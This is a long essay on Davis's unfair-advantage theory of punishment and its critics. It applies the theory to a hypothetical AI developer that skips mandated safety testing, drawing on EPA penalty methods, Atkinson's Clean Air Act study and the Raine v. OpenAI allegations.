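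### From a price to a sentence

Even a perfect ranking doesn't determine how many years a robber should spend in prison. The philosopher Don Scheid made this objection in "Davis and the Unfair-Advantage Theory of Punishment" (1990). If punishment is supposed to cancel an unfair advantage, each punishment must cancel its advantage exactly, so punishing robbers more than thieves isn't enough. In the invented auction, the licences cost $600 and $200, but there is no way to convert those dollars into months in prison.

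In 1993, Davis accepted that his theory needed an exact match but denied that this was a problem. He thought Scheid was looking for a natural fact, like the amount of energy needed to turn ice into water. An exact punishment is more like full payment of a bill. What counts as full payment depends on conventions for setting prices and paying them, and a reasonably just legal system can establish such conventions for crimes.

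This is a good answer to the demand for a natural unit of desert, since a shopper can pay in full for a loaf of bread without knowing its metaphysical value. But shops can charge different prices, and just societies could presumably adopt different scales of punishment. Suppose two societies rank theft, robbery and murder in the same order, but one sets maximum terms of one, three and ten years and the other sets two, ten and thirty. Both have correctly matched the scale of penalties to the scale of crimes, and the seven steps give no reason to prefer either society's terms unless the longer ones are inhumane.

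Dolinko gave the example of California, which in 1983 raised the longest ordinary term for voluntary manslaughter from six years to eleven. The auction might show that manslaughter deserves less punishment than murder, but it is hard to see how it could show whether six or eleven years was right. Davis generally used the auction to produce rankings or rough comparisons, such as "substantially less" for attempts.

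The gaps between penalties matter as well as their order. Von Hirsch imagines a society whose members are almost never violent but have a strong tendency to steal. If it punishes theft with fines, its penalties for violence must be suitably far above those fines. He thinks they should arguably also be severe enough in themselves to express disapproval of such serious crimes. Davis's sixth step ranks penalties but doesn't set the gaps between them. By 1993 Davis had also relaxed the rule for the bottom of the scale, so that the least serious crime needed only a penalty lower than most other crimes receive.

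Scheid's other main objection was that bidders pay for the advantage they expect, which may differ from the advantage the crime brings. A person might pay $600 for a robbery licence and then find that every potential victim had left town. Scheid conceded that the ranking might be the same anyway, especially if the market ran continuously.

Davis has an answer. In 1993 he described the advantage, which he called "cheater's advantage", as the possibilities that the crime opens up in prospect, rather than its outcome. On this definition, expectations are the right thing to price, even if the robber finds nobody to rob. Scheid observed that Davis had effectively added a fifth meaning of "unfair advantage" to the four that Burgh had identified, and Dolinko said he didn't understand it.

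Another mismatch between the licence and the crime is that a licence holder, unlike an ordinary criminal, risks no punishment. The licence should therefore be worth more than the unlicensed crime, and Davis needs to explain why its price measures what the ordinary criminal took. He might say that the criminal acted as if he had permission, even though he lacked the security of real permission.

Even that permission could be worth very little, depending on rules that have nothing to do with desert. Ellis asks whether a licence would also protect its holder from a lawsuit by the victim. If a licence kept a thief out of prison but he still had to repay everything he stole, few people would pay much for it. The price would be higher in a society where victims found it hard to sue, even though the theft would be no worse. Davis would have to specify the rules on lawsuits before the auction could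 produce a meaningful price.

After Davis's 1993 replies, Scheid published a 35-page rejoinder to the theory, *Davis, Unfair Advantage Theory, and Criminal Desert* (1995).

### Whether the argument is circular

A reviewer of Davis's 1993 article suggested that the procedure may be circular. A society can reduce crime by spending more on the police or by punishing more severely. The severity of punishment therefore affects how much of each crime the society has to tolerate, and so the supply of licences. Supply affects the price, and the price is supposed to measure how much punishment the crime deserves. What criminals deserve therefore seems to depend on how severely society already punishes them.

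Davis replied that this confuses the imaginary market with the real world. In the market, society decides how many licences to sell, and the penalty for poaching is either the same for every crime or unnecessary because nobody poaches. Differences in punishment therefore can't cause differences in demand. Heavier sentences may well deter crime in the real world, but he thought we should ignore this effect when calculating what punishment a criminal deserves.

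Davis's reply answers the reviewer's specific charge of circularity. He added that if an objection revealed an irrelevant factor in the market, he would try to filter it out. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it requires him to know in advance which factors are irrelevant to desert. He excludes the deterrent effect of punishment and includes society's fear of a crime because he thinks only the fear should count. A critic who disagrees about either factor will want a different market, which will produce different prices.

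The auction is also not much of an independent check on the seven steps. The fifth step ranks robbery above theft because people fear it more, and the auction gives robbery a higher price because that same fear leads society to offer fewer licences for it. The two procedures agree because both rely on the same judgement. They can disagree when the supply of licences depends on something else, as in Ellis's example of the noisy parties.

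### What is left of Davis's theory

The seven-step method is easier to defend than the auction. It gives a legislature a practical way to rank reasonably similar crimes, and it avoids treating an unsuccessful burglar as though he had done nothing wrong. Davis's reply to Scheid also shows why penalties can be fair without a natural exchange rate between crimes and years in prison. But someone who thinks legislators should rank crimes by how bad they are to suffer could use the same method without believing in unfair advantage.

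The auction explains how a murderer could take a greater advantage than a tax evader, even though far more people want to evade tax. This was a serious problem for earlier versions of fair play. The explanation works because society is less willing to tolerate murder, largely because of what murder does to people. Davis has therefore found a way to express the seriousness of murder as an advantage, but he hasn't shown that the advantage makes murder serious. In practice, his position is close to Stichter's view that the size of a penalty can depend on whatever led legislators to prohibit the conduct.

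Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether punishment mainly expresses blame. Von Hirsch thinks condemnation is essential to punishment, so punishing someone more heavily condemns their conduct as more reprehensible. On this view, harm and culpability are the obvious measures of how severe a punishment should be, and he notes that Finland's sentencing law of 1976 and Sweden's of 1988 explicitly emphasise both. Davis thinks blaming and punishing are different activities, and complains that other theorists assume the same principles govern them.

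Von Hirsch's argument is more convincing for murder, where blame seems essential to the sentence. Davis's view is more plausible for offences that carry less stigma. Von Hirsch places some civil penalties halfway between licence fees and criminal punishments. In these cases, the law forbids the conduct even to people willing to pay, but doesn't necessarily treat it as reprehensible. A fine for missing a safety test could be such a penalty, at least when the danger was small.

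Von Hirsch and Davis would also give different reasons why a deliberate violation deserves more punishment than an accidental one. Von Hirsch would say that the deliberate offender is more culpable. Davis asks what each offender would bid for a licence to break the rule. Somebody who might break it through no fault of his own would bid little, since he would need the licence only in rare and unforeseeable circumstances, while somebody who plans to break it knows that he will use the licence. Davis could therefore allow a heavier penalty for a developer that decided to skip its tests than for one that missed a test by accident, without having to decide how much either was to blame.

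## Auctioning a licence to skip AI safety tests

Davis designed his auction for crimes such as theft and robbery, but it is easy to apply to a testing rule. In a hypothetical example, five developers must each complete eight weeks of evaluations and red-teaming before releasing their next model, and the government sells a few licences to skip the work once. The developer in the main case would pay up to $200 million, its entire expected gain. The others would pay up to $150 million, $90 million, $60 million and $30 million, perhaps because they have weaker models to sell. Each winner pays the highest losing bid.

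| Licences offered | Price of each licence | Top bidder's gain | What the top bidder keeps after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $90 million | $200 million | $110 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $200 million | $140 million |

The top bidder takes the same shortcut and gains the same amount in every row, but the price falls from $150 million to $60 million as the government offers more licences. The price therefore depends on how many untested releases society will tolerate, which is hard to decide when the harm is only a raised risk. The price never equals the top bidder's gain, because the other developers' bids set it.

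Each bid in the table also stays the same however many licences the government sells. That assumption is reasonable for thieves, since a stolen wallet is worth about as much to one thief whether or not another steals a different wallet. But a head start is worth less if competitors have one too. Of the top bidder's $200 million gain, $120 million comes at the expense of rivals. If all five developers skipped their tests, nobody would be eight weeks ahead, and the top bidder's gain would shrink to $80 million at most. A developer would therefore need to know who else was getting a licence before deciding how much to bid.

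### From a price to a share of the market

Davis uses prices only to rank offences, so he would not turn a price of $90 million into a fine of $90 million. If a licence to file a required safety report a month late cost $2 million, skipping the tests would rank as the more serious offence. That ranking would allow maximum fines of $1 million for late filing and $10 million for skipping the tests, or $50 million and $5 billion.

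The auction can even rank offences in an order that looks wrong. In the cheap-test variant, skipping the test is worth only $200,000 to a developer. If that were true for all five developers and nobody else bid, a licence would sell for no more than $200,000, even if the government offered only one. Scarcity made Davis's murder licence expensive, but it can't push a price above what the losing bidders would pay. Skipping the test would therefore rank below filing a report late, although it exposes the public to an expected loss of $100 million.

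A sanction in proportion to the market share gained differs from Davis's proposal. He sets the same maximum penalty for everyone who commits a given offence, based on the advantage an offender could expect from it. A market-share rule would charge two developers different amounts for skipping the same tests, depending on how well their models sold, and a developer whose model sold poorly might pay nothing.

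Several arguments could support such a rule, but they lead to different amounts. If wrongdoers shouldn't keep what they gained, the developer should give up its net profit, whether or not the profit came with a larger share of the market. If the aim is to deter shortcuts, the penalty also has to account for the chance that the shortcut goes undetected. If the aim is to repay the rivals that lost customers, their losses should set the amount.

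Any of these arguments would also have to separate gains the shortcut caused from gains that merely followed it. Bayern discusses the philosopher John Mackie's example of a businessman who speeds to reach a meeting on time and wins a $100,000 contract. Mackie suggested that fair-play theory would fine him $100,000. Bayern replies that the speeding may not have caused the profit at all, and was certainly not its only cause. Similarly, a developer that releases early and gains ten points of market share may owe most of them to a better model or a lower price.

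### Fines, carelessness and companies

Davis wrote in 1993 that he had designed his method for criminal punishment and its "close relatives". A civil fine meant to punish or deter is plausibly a close relative, since it differs from a criminal fine mainly in procedure and stigma. Compensation is not one. Bayern, following C. L. Ten, explains that an offender may owe the victim for the loss and, separately, owe society for the unfair advantage. Fair-play theory concerns only what the offender owes society, so a court can't use it to decide how much a developer should pay users injured by a faulty model. Paying those users also doesn't settle what the developer owes society.

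Carelessness is harder to deal with. The hypothetical developer skips its tests on purpose, but another developer might release a model sincerely believing that a contractor had finished testing it. Most retributivists would ask whether that developer should have checked.

In "Strict Liability" (1987), Davis argued that people can deserve punishment even for faultless conduct. Strict liability means the prosecution doesn't have to prove fault, such as intention or negligence. One of his examples was a driver convicted of speeding after his cruise control stuck and the car accelerated without warning. Davis held that the driver still had an advantage over people who obeyed the law, because he drove well above the limit.

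Dolinko found this baffling, since a driver in a runaway car is likely to be terrified and trying to slow down. He has a point about the driver, but a company that misses its tests by accident still saves the $20 million and sells its model eight weeks early. The mistake may please its shareholders as much as a deliberate violation would have.

Davis still ranked intentional offences above reckless ones, reckless above negligent, and negligent above faultless, since a licence is worth less to somebody who doesn't plan to use it. He would therefore punish a developer less for carelessly losing track of its safety tests than for deciding to skip them. A sanction equal to the actual gain would be the same in both cases if each gained the developer $200 million.

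Other retributivists object to punishing the faultless developer at all. Simons (1997), in *When Is Strict Criminal Liability Just?*, explains that strict liability poses little problem for those who think desert depends only on the harm done, but seems "flatly inconsistent" with the view that desert depends on culpability. The Heritage Foundation's *Retribution and Overcriminalization* objects similarly to regulatory offences, on the ground that punishment without a firm basis in retribution is unjust.

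Simons also shows that adding the word "knowingly" to a statute may not help. He imagines a legislature that wants to imprison anybody who causes a forest fire, with or without fault. After law professors complain, it instead sets a five-year sentence for anybody who knowingly carries a match near a forest and thereby causes a fire. The offender only has to know about the match, and carrying a match isn't culpable enough to deserve five years. A law against knowingly releasing a model that lacks complete tests could have the same defect if the developer only had to know that it was releasing the model, not that the tests were incomplete.

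When the offender is a company, someone must also decide whose conduct counts. Brotman's *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives* (2014) explains that, in the US federal courts of appeals, a corporation is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the corporation. Brotman considers the rule unfair and bad policy.

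Davis's theory fits part of this rule quite well. An engineer who skips a test so that the company can meet a launch date takes an advantage for the company, while one who skips it to sabotage the launch does not. But the federal rule applies even if the directors forbade the shortcut and tried to prevent it. By Davis's reasoning, a licence covering only violations that happen despite a company's best efforts should be worth much less than one covering violations that its directors order, so a company that did its best to prevent the shortcut should face a lower maximum penalty.

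Some American law already makes this kind of distinction. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how several areas of federal and state law moved from strict liability for employees' wrongdoing towards reducing a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports the wrongdoing itself. Davis could accept the reduction for a compliance programme, because the programme makes violations less likely and a licence less useful. He would find the reduction for reporting harder to explain, because the company has already taken the advantage by then.

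### Voluntary rules and rules that firms write themselves

A licence to skip a purely voluntary test would be worth nothing, because nobody would bid for permission to do something that is already legal. A developer that skips such a test may save money that its competitors chose to spend, but it takes no liberty that they lack. The exception is a test that reasonable care requires even though no statute does. A competitor that runs this test has accepted a real burden, but a developer that skips it may have had little warning that a court would later expect it.

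A developer can gain an unfair advantage by breaking a public promise. If it advertises eight weeks of testing and runs two, it misleads its customers and may win business from competitors that described their testing honestly. Its unfair gain is the value of the false claim, which could be much less than $200 million if few customers chose the model because of the testing. The case for unfairness is stronger if several developers promise one another that they will all test for eight weeks, because each then accepts the delay partly in return for the others accepting it.

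The theory is harder to apply when the law requires each developer to write its own safety rules and follow them, as California's SB 53 does for the largest developers. Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of tests and completes six, while another promises two weeks and completes two. Only the first has broken its rule, yet it has carried three times the burden. It is strange to say that it took unfair advantage of the second developer, which released its model a month earlier.

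The auction makes this worse because a licence to ignore a promise of eight weeks of testing would sell for more than a licence to ignore a promise of two. The more cautious developer would therefore face the heavier maximum penalty for breaking its promise.

A defender of fair play could answer that all developers share the burden of doing what they have published. This is true, but keeping a weak promise is a much lighter burden than keeping a strict one. The theory works better if the law sets a minimum amount of testing for everybody and treats any promise beyond that as a question of honesty.

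### When every developer cuts the same corner

If all five developers skip the eight weeks of testing, none of them gains a lead over the others. Each still makes some actual gain, because it saves its testing costs and may start selling to new customers sooner. But none takes $120 million from its rivals, as the developer in the main case did, and most of the reason for calling the conduct unfair to rivals no longer applies.

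Davis wouldn't accept this conclusion, although the auction seems to confirm it. With five licences for five developers, there is no losing bid and the price is zero, but there may be far more real violations than licences. If society would tolerate only one untested release, the price remains $150 million even when all five developers have broken the rule.

Widespread violations might even raise the price. If they alarmed society enough to cut the number of licences from three to one, as in Ellis's example of the noisy parties, the price would rise from $60 million to $150 million. Developers would then deserve a heavier penalty for an industry-wide shortcut than for an isolated one, even though each had gained less from it.

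That result may be sensible, since five untested models are more dangerous than one. But it is hard to describe as a response to unfair advantage. The $150 million price measures what a developer could gain if the others kept the rule. In this industry the others are breaking it, so each developer would be penalised for an advantage it doesn't have.

One way to restore the unfairness is to look beyond the five developers. A smaller company may have stayed out of the market because it couldn't afford the tests, and it would have a good complaint against competitors that never ran them. Airlines and drug makers also follow expensive safety rules, and they might resent an industry that ignores its own. But the wider the group, the less the complaint has to do with competition, since airlines don't lose passengers when an AI developer skips red-teaming.

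### When the lead disappears before the sanction

An eight-week lead will often be gone long before a regulator finishes investigating. If punishment exists to remove an unfair advantage, it matters whether a fine is justified only while the developer still has that advantage.

The legal philosopher John Finnis thought it need not. In his view, offenders gain the advantage when they wrongly prefer their own will to the law, and only punishment can take it away. Bayern finds little support for this in Finnis's essay beyond a similar assertion by Thomas Aquinas. Bayern gives the example of a student who copies an answer in an exam, then changes it back before handing in the paper. It would be odd to insist that the student still has an unfair advantage over the class.

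A developer could do something similar by releasing an untested model, withdrawing it three days later and running the tests. If it signed no customers in those three days, its competitors would be in about the same position as before. But the developer would have exposed the model's users to danger, and it can't undo that. Bayern's argument therefore gives competitors a much stronger reason to drop their complaint than it gives users.

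Bayern also argues that burdens from other sources can take the place of punishment. He imagines that a murder victim's brother locks the killer in a basement that copies the state prison, for exactly as long as the legal sentence. On a fair-play account, Bayern can't see what would justify the state in imprisoning the killer again. The burden must result from the offence, so a thief who later loses money on the stock market gets no reduction. By this reasoning, a developer has already suffered part of its punishment if customers leave when they learn about the missing tests, but not if it loses the same amount on an unrelated product.

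Changes in the law raise a further difficulty. If a legislature repeals an offence before the trial, Bayern thinks it may be signalling that the freedom the offender took no longer counts as an unfair benefit. Testing methods for AI models change quickly, so a regulator could easily drop a test as useless a year after a developer skipped it. The developer's competitors would still have lost eight weeks to the test while it was compulsory, so it isn't obvious that dropping the test removes the unfairness.

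Bayern concludes that punishment seems unjust when no unfair advantage remains. Applied to AI, this view would excuse a developer that had squandered its gains and would give every developer a reason to drag out its case. Davis avoids the problem because he values the advantage by what it was expected to be worth beforehand. If a rival releases a better model a week after the developer's launch and wipes out its extra sales, the developer gains only the $20 million it saved on testing, but the price of a licence does not change. This makes his measure more stable, but the developer could face a penalty based partly on profits it never made.

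### The rivals that tested and the people at risk

Fair-play theory treats the offence as unfair to everybody who obeys the law. But when a developer skips its tests, its rivals and the public have more specific complaints. The rivals may have lost customers because they waited to finish their own tests, and the public has faced a danger that the skipped tests might have revealed.

The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell makes the best case for the rivals. His *Competition Wrongs* (2020) argues that businesses can wrong a competitor by breaking rules that exist to protect somebody else. In one of his examples, the Californian car service Diva Limousine sued Uber, alleging that Uber saved money by unlawfully classifying its drivers as independent contractors and so took business from companies that obeyed the law. The trial court let Diva's claim proceed, even though California's labour law exists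 to protect workers. Competitors have also sued each other over violations of environmental regulations, which resemble a testing rule more closely than labour law does.

Davis would give a different explanation from Cornell's. Cornell considers whether competitors have a right to each other's compliance, as players in a board game do, and rejects this for markets because a company that breaks a rule and damages only itself doesn't seem to wrong its competitors. On Cornell's view, if an untested model fails and nobody buys it, rivals have nothing to complain about, whereas Davis would say that the developer took the same advantage as if the model had sold well.

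Cornell also rejects the idea that an offender wrongs its rivals by benefiting from a cooperative scheme without contributing. Everyone who contributes would have that complaint equally, so it can't explain why a taxi company has a grievance against Uber that a fast-food restaurant lacks. The idea also suggests the wrong remedy, which is making the offender hand over its profits. Cornell thinks the wrong consists at least partly in what the competitor lost.

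He illustrates this with a dispute between the pomegranate juice maker POM Wonderful and Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola sold a juice with "pomegranate blueberry" in large letters on the label, though it contained only 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. If the label confused shoppers so much that they bought neither product, POM would lose sales while Coca-Cola gained almost nothing, so Coca-Cola's gain would be a poor measure of the wrong to POM. Similarly, if an untested AI model failed badly enough to frighten customers away from similar products, its developer's rivals could lose more than the developer made.

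Cornell argues that a company usually doesn't have to answer for taking a competitor's customers, because competition benefits society. It loses that excuse when it competes in a way that defeats the purpose of competition. The competitor can then complain about its own loss, even though it never had a right to its customers. He compares this to public nuisance, an old form of lawsuit in which someone who suffers a special harm from a wrong against the community can claim damages.

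The opposing view is that losing business doesn't wrong anybody unless it violates a right. Ronald Dworkin compared competitors to swimmers in separate lanes, where one can defeat another without crossing into the other's lane. Arthur Ripstein similarly held that a person who builds a better mousetrap doesn't wrong the competitor who loses customers. If they are right, the rivals' lawsuits may be useful for enforcing rules that protect the public, but the rivals have no moral complaint of their own.

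American courts often say that competition law protects "competition, not competitors", and they limit who can sue. As Cornell acknowledges, the Supreme Court rejected a company's anti-racketeering claim over a competitor's alleged tax fraud, even though tax evasion is fair-play theorists' favourite example of taking an unfair advantage. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) used the same principle to oppose a bill that would stop certain platforms from favouring their own products. It warned that treating harm to competitors as harm to consumers in law may reward less efficient firms for seeking protection from regulators.

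This worry is reasonable for AI testing, because a developer with a slow research team would benefit from a rule that delayed everybody else, and might complain about shortcuts mainly because it was losing. Cornell partly answers it by asking whether the conduct undermined the public benefits of competition. Skipping a test that protects the public undermines those benefits, while skipping a pointless one may not. But the rivals' complaint then depends on the purpose of the rule, which is to protect other people.

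The public also has a stronger claim than rival developers do. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes a model in which liability depends on how much risk each party imposes on the other and whether the defendant has an excuse. Developers that all skip their tests impose similar commercial risks on one another. The public imposes no comparable risk on developers, so its claim holds even when every developer skips its tests, while a rival's might not. When the juice case returned to the trial court, Coca-Cola was free to argue that POM had "unclean hands" because it had misled consumers too. A developer could make the same argument against a rival that had skipped its own tests.

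Each group can claim less than $200 million. The rivals can claim $120 million if their losses match what the developer took from them. The public can claim $100 million for expected harm, if exposure to a risk counts as a loss.

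## Estimating what a developer gains by skipping tests

A regulator would have to estimate a real developer's gain by comparing its actual profit with the profit it would have made if it had run the tests. The actual profit is in the developer's accounts, but the regulator would have to reconstruct the other figure from plans, forecasts and the experience of similar companies.

### The parts of the gain

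Even to estimate avoided cost, where budgets and invoices provide a starting point, a court would have to decide which tests the developer would have run and how much they would have cost. It would also need to know whether the developer abandoned the tests or ran them after the release, because delaying tests saves much less than never running them.

An early release also brings in revenue sooner, and how much that is worth depends on how customers pay and when they leave. Suppose a group of customers will buy a one-year contract whenever the model comes out, and the developer makes $100 million in profit from them. Getting that profit eight weeks early is worth about $1.2 million at an interest rate of 8% a year. If the same customers instead pay weekly, at the same annual rate, and all leave on a fixed date when a rival releases something better, the early release brings in eight extra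 weeks of profit, or about $15 million.

A court would need the contracts, the subscription records and the release plans for later models to tell which of these is closer to the truth. It would also have to subtract what customers were already paying for the developer's older models, because a customer who moves from a $20 subscription to a $30 one adds only $10 to revenue.

Customers who switch from rivals account for $120 million of the gain in the main case. Sign-up and cancellation records could show how many people switched after the release, though a court would probably need the rivals' records too. Their reasons for switching are harder to establish. Some would have come eight weeks later, once the developer had finished its tests, so the shortcut only brought their payments forward. Others would have settled with a rival by then, and the court would have to assume how long they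 would have stayed there.

A developer that seems to be ahead may also raise money on better terms. Suppose it raises $1 billion from investors who value the company at $25 billion, including the new money, but would have valued it at $20 billion without the early release. It sells them 4% of its shares instead of 5%, so the company receives $1 billion either way, but its existing shareholders keep an extra 1%. A court would need the investors' valuations and correspondence, and would have to assume what they would have offered two months later. It would also have to avoid counting the same gain twice, because investors pay more for a company when they expect it to make more profit.

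The effect on hiring is probably the hardest to value. Records of job offers might show that more engineers accepted after the release, but a court would have to guess which of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere and what difference they made. The $200 million in the main case includes nothing for investment or hiring.

### How the EPA calculates avoided and delayed costs

Since 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based civil penalties for air and water pollution on violators' gains. In a notice explaining its method, the agency says that recovering the gain prevents violators from obtaining "an unfair financial advantage over their competitors" that paid to comply (EPA, 2005). A fair-play theorist would recognise this reason. The agency then adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation, so that the violator ends up worse off than companies that obeyed the law.

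Since 1984 the agency has calculated most of these gains with a computer model named BEN, short for "benefit". BEN compares the cost of complying on time with the cost of complying late. It converts both to their present value on the day the violation began, because a company that can pay a bill later can invest the money in the meantime. In outline:

gain = (present value of complying on time − present value of complying late) × investment growth up to the penalty date.

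Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution*, a 2023 study of air-pollution penalties, gives the example of a plant that should have installed equipment in 2000 but waited until 2010, when it paid $1 million.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying on time | $1 million, reduced to 2000 prices using an index of construction costs | $708,192 |
| Cost of complying late | $1 million paid in 2010, discounted to 2000 using an average company's cost of capital | $426,003 |
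| Gain in 2000 | $708,192 − $426,003 | $282,189 |
| Gain in 2010 | $282,189 plus investment returns up to 2010 | About $662,000 |

Another way to understand the result is that the plant could invest the $708,192 it should have spent in 2000. At the same rates of return, the money would grow to about $1.66 million by 2010. The plant could then buy the equipment for $1 million and keep about $662,000.

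The rate of return makes a large difference over such a long period. The agency also has a rule of thumb that delaying a cost is worth 5% of it per year, which gives about $630,000 on a $1 million bill after ten years. Atkinson notes that the figure would be $967,000 at 7%.

The real model also allows for tax, since spending on compliance reduces a company's tax bill. Some of its standard assumptions favour the violator. For example, it assumes the highest tax rate, which makes the estimated gain smaller. The agency uses BEN mainly to negotiate settlements. If a case goes to trial, it relies on an expert witness instead, partly because nobody can cross-examine a computer model.

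BEN would be easy to apply to an AI developer's testing costs. Suppose a developer releases its model first and completes $20 million of tests eight weeks late. At a return of 8% a year, and ignoring tax and price changes, the developer gains only about $240,000 from the delay. If it never runs the tests, as in the main case, it saves the full $20 million plus whatever it earns by investing the money.

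Either way, BEN would leave out the $180 million in extra profit, because it assumes that the violator's revenue would have been the same if it had complied. That assumption is reasonable for a power station that delays fitting a filter, since it can sell about as much electricity without one, but poor for a developer that skips tests to start selling sooner.

### Gains from extra sales

The agency calls gains beyond avoided or delayed costs *illegal competitive advantage*. One of its examples is selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market. No spending on pollution control would have made those sales legal, so the seller's gain has little to do with the costs it avoided.

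In 1996 EPA asked the public how to calculate such gains. Most who commented on this thought a general computer model was impossible, and EPA agreed. BEN can leave out a company's customers and competitors only because it holds revenue constant. If revenue can change, the calculation depends on what the company sells, who else sells it and what buyers would have done otherwise. EPA decided to examine each case separately instead of publishing a formula.

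Twelve days after that notice came out, the agency received advice from a panel of mostly academic economists. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory Panel* (2005) found the term "illegal competitive advantage" unhelpful. The agency had divided such cases into four categories, including gaining market share. The panel wanted to replace them all with the single question of how much the violation had raised the company's profits.

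The panel's doubts about market share apply to matching a penalty to competitive advantage. It is hard to know what share a company would have had if it had complied, and any increase may have other causes. A larger share also isn't valuable in itself. A developer could win half of its rivals' customers by charging less than it costs to serve them, which would increase its market share without producing any gain.

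Avoided cost can be misleading too, even when the accounts are accurate. Suppose complying with a pollution rule would add $10 to the cost of each unit a factory makes. The factory makes 120 units while breaking the rule, but it would have made only 100 if it had complied, because the last 20 would not have been worth making at the higher cost. Its avoided cost appears to be $1,200, or $10 for each of the 120 units. But if the profit on the last 20 units falls steadily from $10 to nothing, those units earn only $100 in total. Adding the $1,000 saved on the first 100 units gives a true gain of $1,100.

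This error matters less for AI, because a developer pays for most tests once per model, however many people use it. The panel accepted avoided cost as a fair measure when compliance affects only fixed costs like these. But it assumed that the company would have sold the same amount if it had complied, and a developer that has to wait eight weeks will not sell the same amount.

A closer comparison is a business that opens before it has a permit. The panel imagined a company that starts operating six months too early, in a market where a new business takes a year to reach full sales. The early start keeps raising its sales after those six months, until the date when it would have reached full sales if it had opened legally.

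With invented figures, suppose the company's profit rises steadily over its first year from nothing to $10 million a month, then stays there. Starting six months early puts it $60 million ahead. It earns only $15 million of this during those six months and the other $45 million over the following year. A regulator that counted only the profits from the illegal period would miss three-quarters of the gain.

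The panel was reluctant to go much further than this. It recognised that a violator might gain loyal customers or useful experience, but estimates become more speculative the longer the effect lasts. It thought that linking a permanent change in market share to a head start would probably be "too speculative to withstand scrutiny". An AI developer might skip its tests because it hopes that an early lead will last for years. If the lead does last, most of the developer's gain will be long-term, which is the kind a regulator is least able to prove.

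The panel had heard about a company that painted car parts and broke environmental rules to fill an unexpectedly large order from Chrysler. Part of the company's gain was the chance of more business from Chrysler, which would be hard to measure. For some cases like this, the panel suggested the simpler approach of estimating what it would have cost the company to fill the same order legally if it had known about the order in time.

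One way to estimate a developer's gain from skipping tests is to calculate what it would have cost to complete them by the same release date, perhaps by starting earlier or hiring more testers. If that would have cost $50 million, the developer could argue that it gained only $50 million, since it could have made the early sales legally. A court would have to decide whether the developer could have finished the tests in time. Some tests need the finished model, and eight weeks of testing may not fit into one week however many people the developer hires.

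A violator's gain is also harder to estimate when a few large companies compete, as in advanced AI, because it depends on how rivals respond. The panel compared several standard economic models of such markets and found that avoided cost understates the gain in one and overstates it in others. It did not recommend any of the models for general use.

Panel members also debated whether to measure the profit a violator expected or the profit it made. Their example was a company that illegally builds on a wetland and then fails. Its actual gain is zero, although it presumably broke the law because it expected to make money. Most members could imagine cases in which expected profit would be the better measure, but they could not find a rule to cover every case. Davis would use expected profit. The panel suggested looking for evidence of expected profit in the business plan that the company's executives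 and board had approved. A developer's launch plan might contain a similar forecast and possibly compare different release dates.

Despite these problems, the panel recommended that the agency use avoided and delayed costs, rather than estimate extra profits, unless the result would clearly be far too high or too low. In the main case the result would be far too low, since the avoided cost is only a tenth of the gain.

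The agency and its advisers also disagreed about whether gain is easier to measure than harm. EPA had rejected a proposal to base penalties on the smaller of the violator's gain and the damage to society. It thought this would be unfair to companies that had obeyed the law, and that putting a monetary value on environmental damage would usually be infeasible. The panel was more optimistic because economists had been developing ways to value such damage for 40 years, and it urged the agency to explore harm-based penalties for at least some violations.

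The agency's caution about valuing harm seems more reasonable for AI, because regulators can use earlier oil spills to estimate the damage from a new one but have no such record of AI disasters. Still, the difficulty of valuing harm doesn't make a forecast of lost sales reliable.

### Penalties that left a profit

Even a regulator that can calculate the gain may not recover it. Atkinson examined 845 civil court cases that the federal government brought under the Clean Air Act against fixed sources of pollution, such as power plants and refineries. For each, he used the agency's data and BEN's basic method to estimate how much the company had gained by complying late. He then subtracted the penalty, including any required spending on extra environmental projects.

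The agency's database does not record when each violation began or ended. Atkinson therefore measured the delay as the time between the agency's referral of the case to the Department of Justice and the complaint in court, a median of 2.3 years. Violations begin before the referral, and companies generally comply only after they settle, so the true delays were almost certainly longer.

In 36% of cases, the violation was still profitable after the company paid the penalty. Across all the cases, penalties totaled $961 million and estimated gains totaled $4.15 billion, so the penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as large to remove the gains.

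The shortfall came from the largest cases. Among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top tenth it was 7.9 times. Companies with small gains often paid far more in penalties than they had saved.

One of the large cases involved the copper company ASARCO, which settled with the government in 2015 over emissions from a smelter in Arizona. The government estimated that complying would cost the company $150 million. Atkinson calculates that ASARCO had gained $32.6 million by delaying. The company paid a $4.5 million fine and agreed to spend $9 million on other projects, including paving a local road, which left it $19.1 million ahead. Using the actual dates and the final cost of the work, he estimates the gain may have been as high as $185 million.

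Atkinson's estimates could be wrong in either direction. His published formulas leave out BEN's tax adjustment, which would usually make the gains smaller. But he also used short delays and counted no extra sales, which would make his estimates too low. The compliance costs would have to be about five times too high for the violations, taken together, to be unprofitable. The study also covers only companies that the government caught, while a company deciding whether to break the law would consider its chance of escaping a penalty.

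The law allowed a larger penalty in every case where Atkinson found that the company had profited. He thinks officials most likely chose smaller penalties because they had limited resources and wanted the pollution to stop quickly. A company facing a much larger fine might fight it in court for years while continuing to pollute. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if a developer offered to run the missing tests immediately in return for a small fine. Accepting might be the best way to protect the public from that model, but other developers would see that the shortcut had been profitable.

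### GPT-4o and OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that powered its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months about his distress. In the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they make allegations about how OpenAI tested the model.

The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. Citing unnamed reports, it alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the date. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

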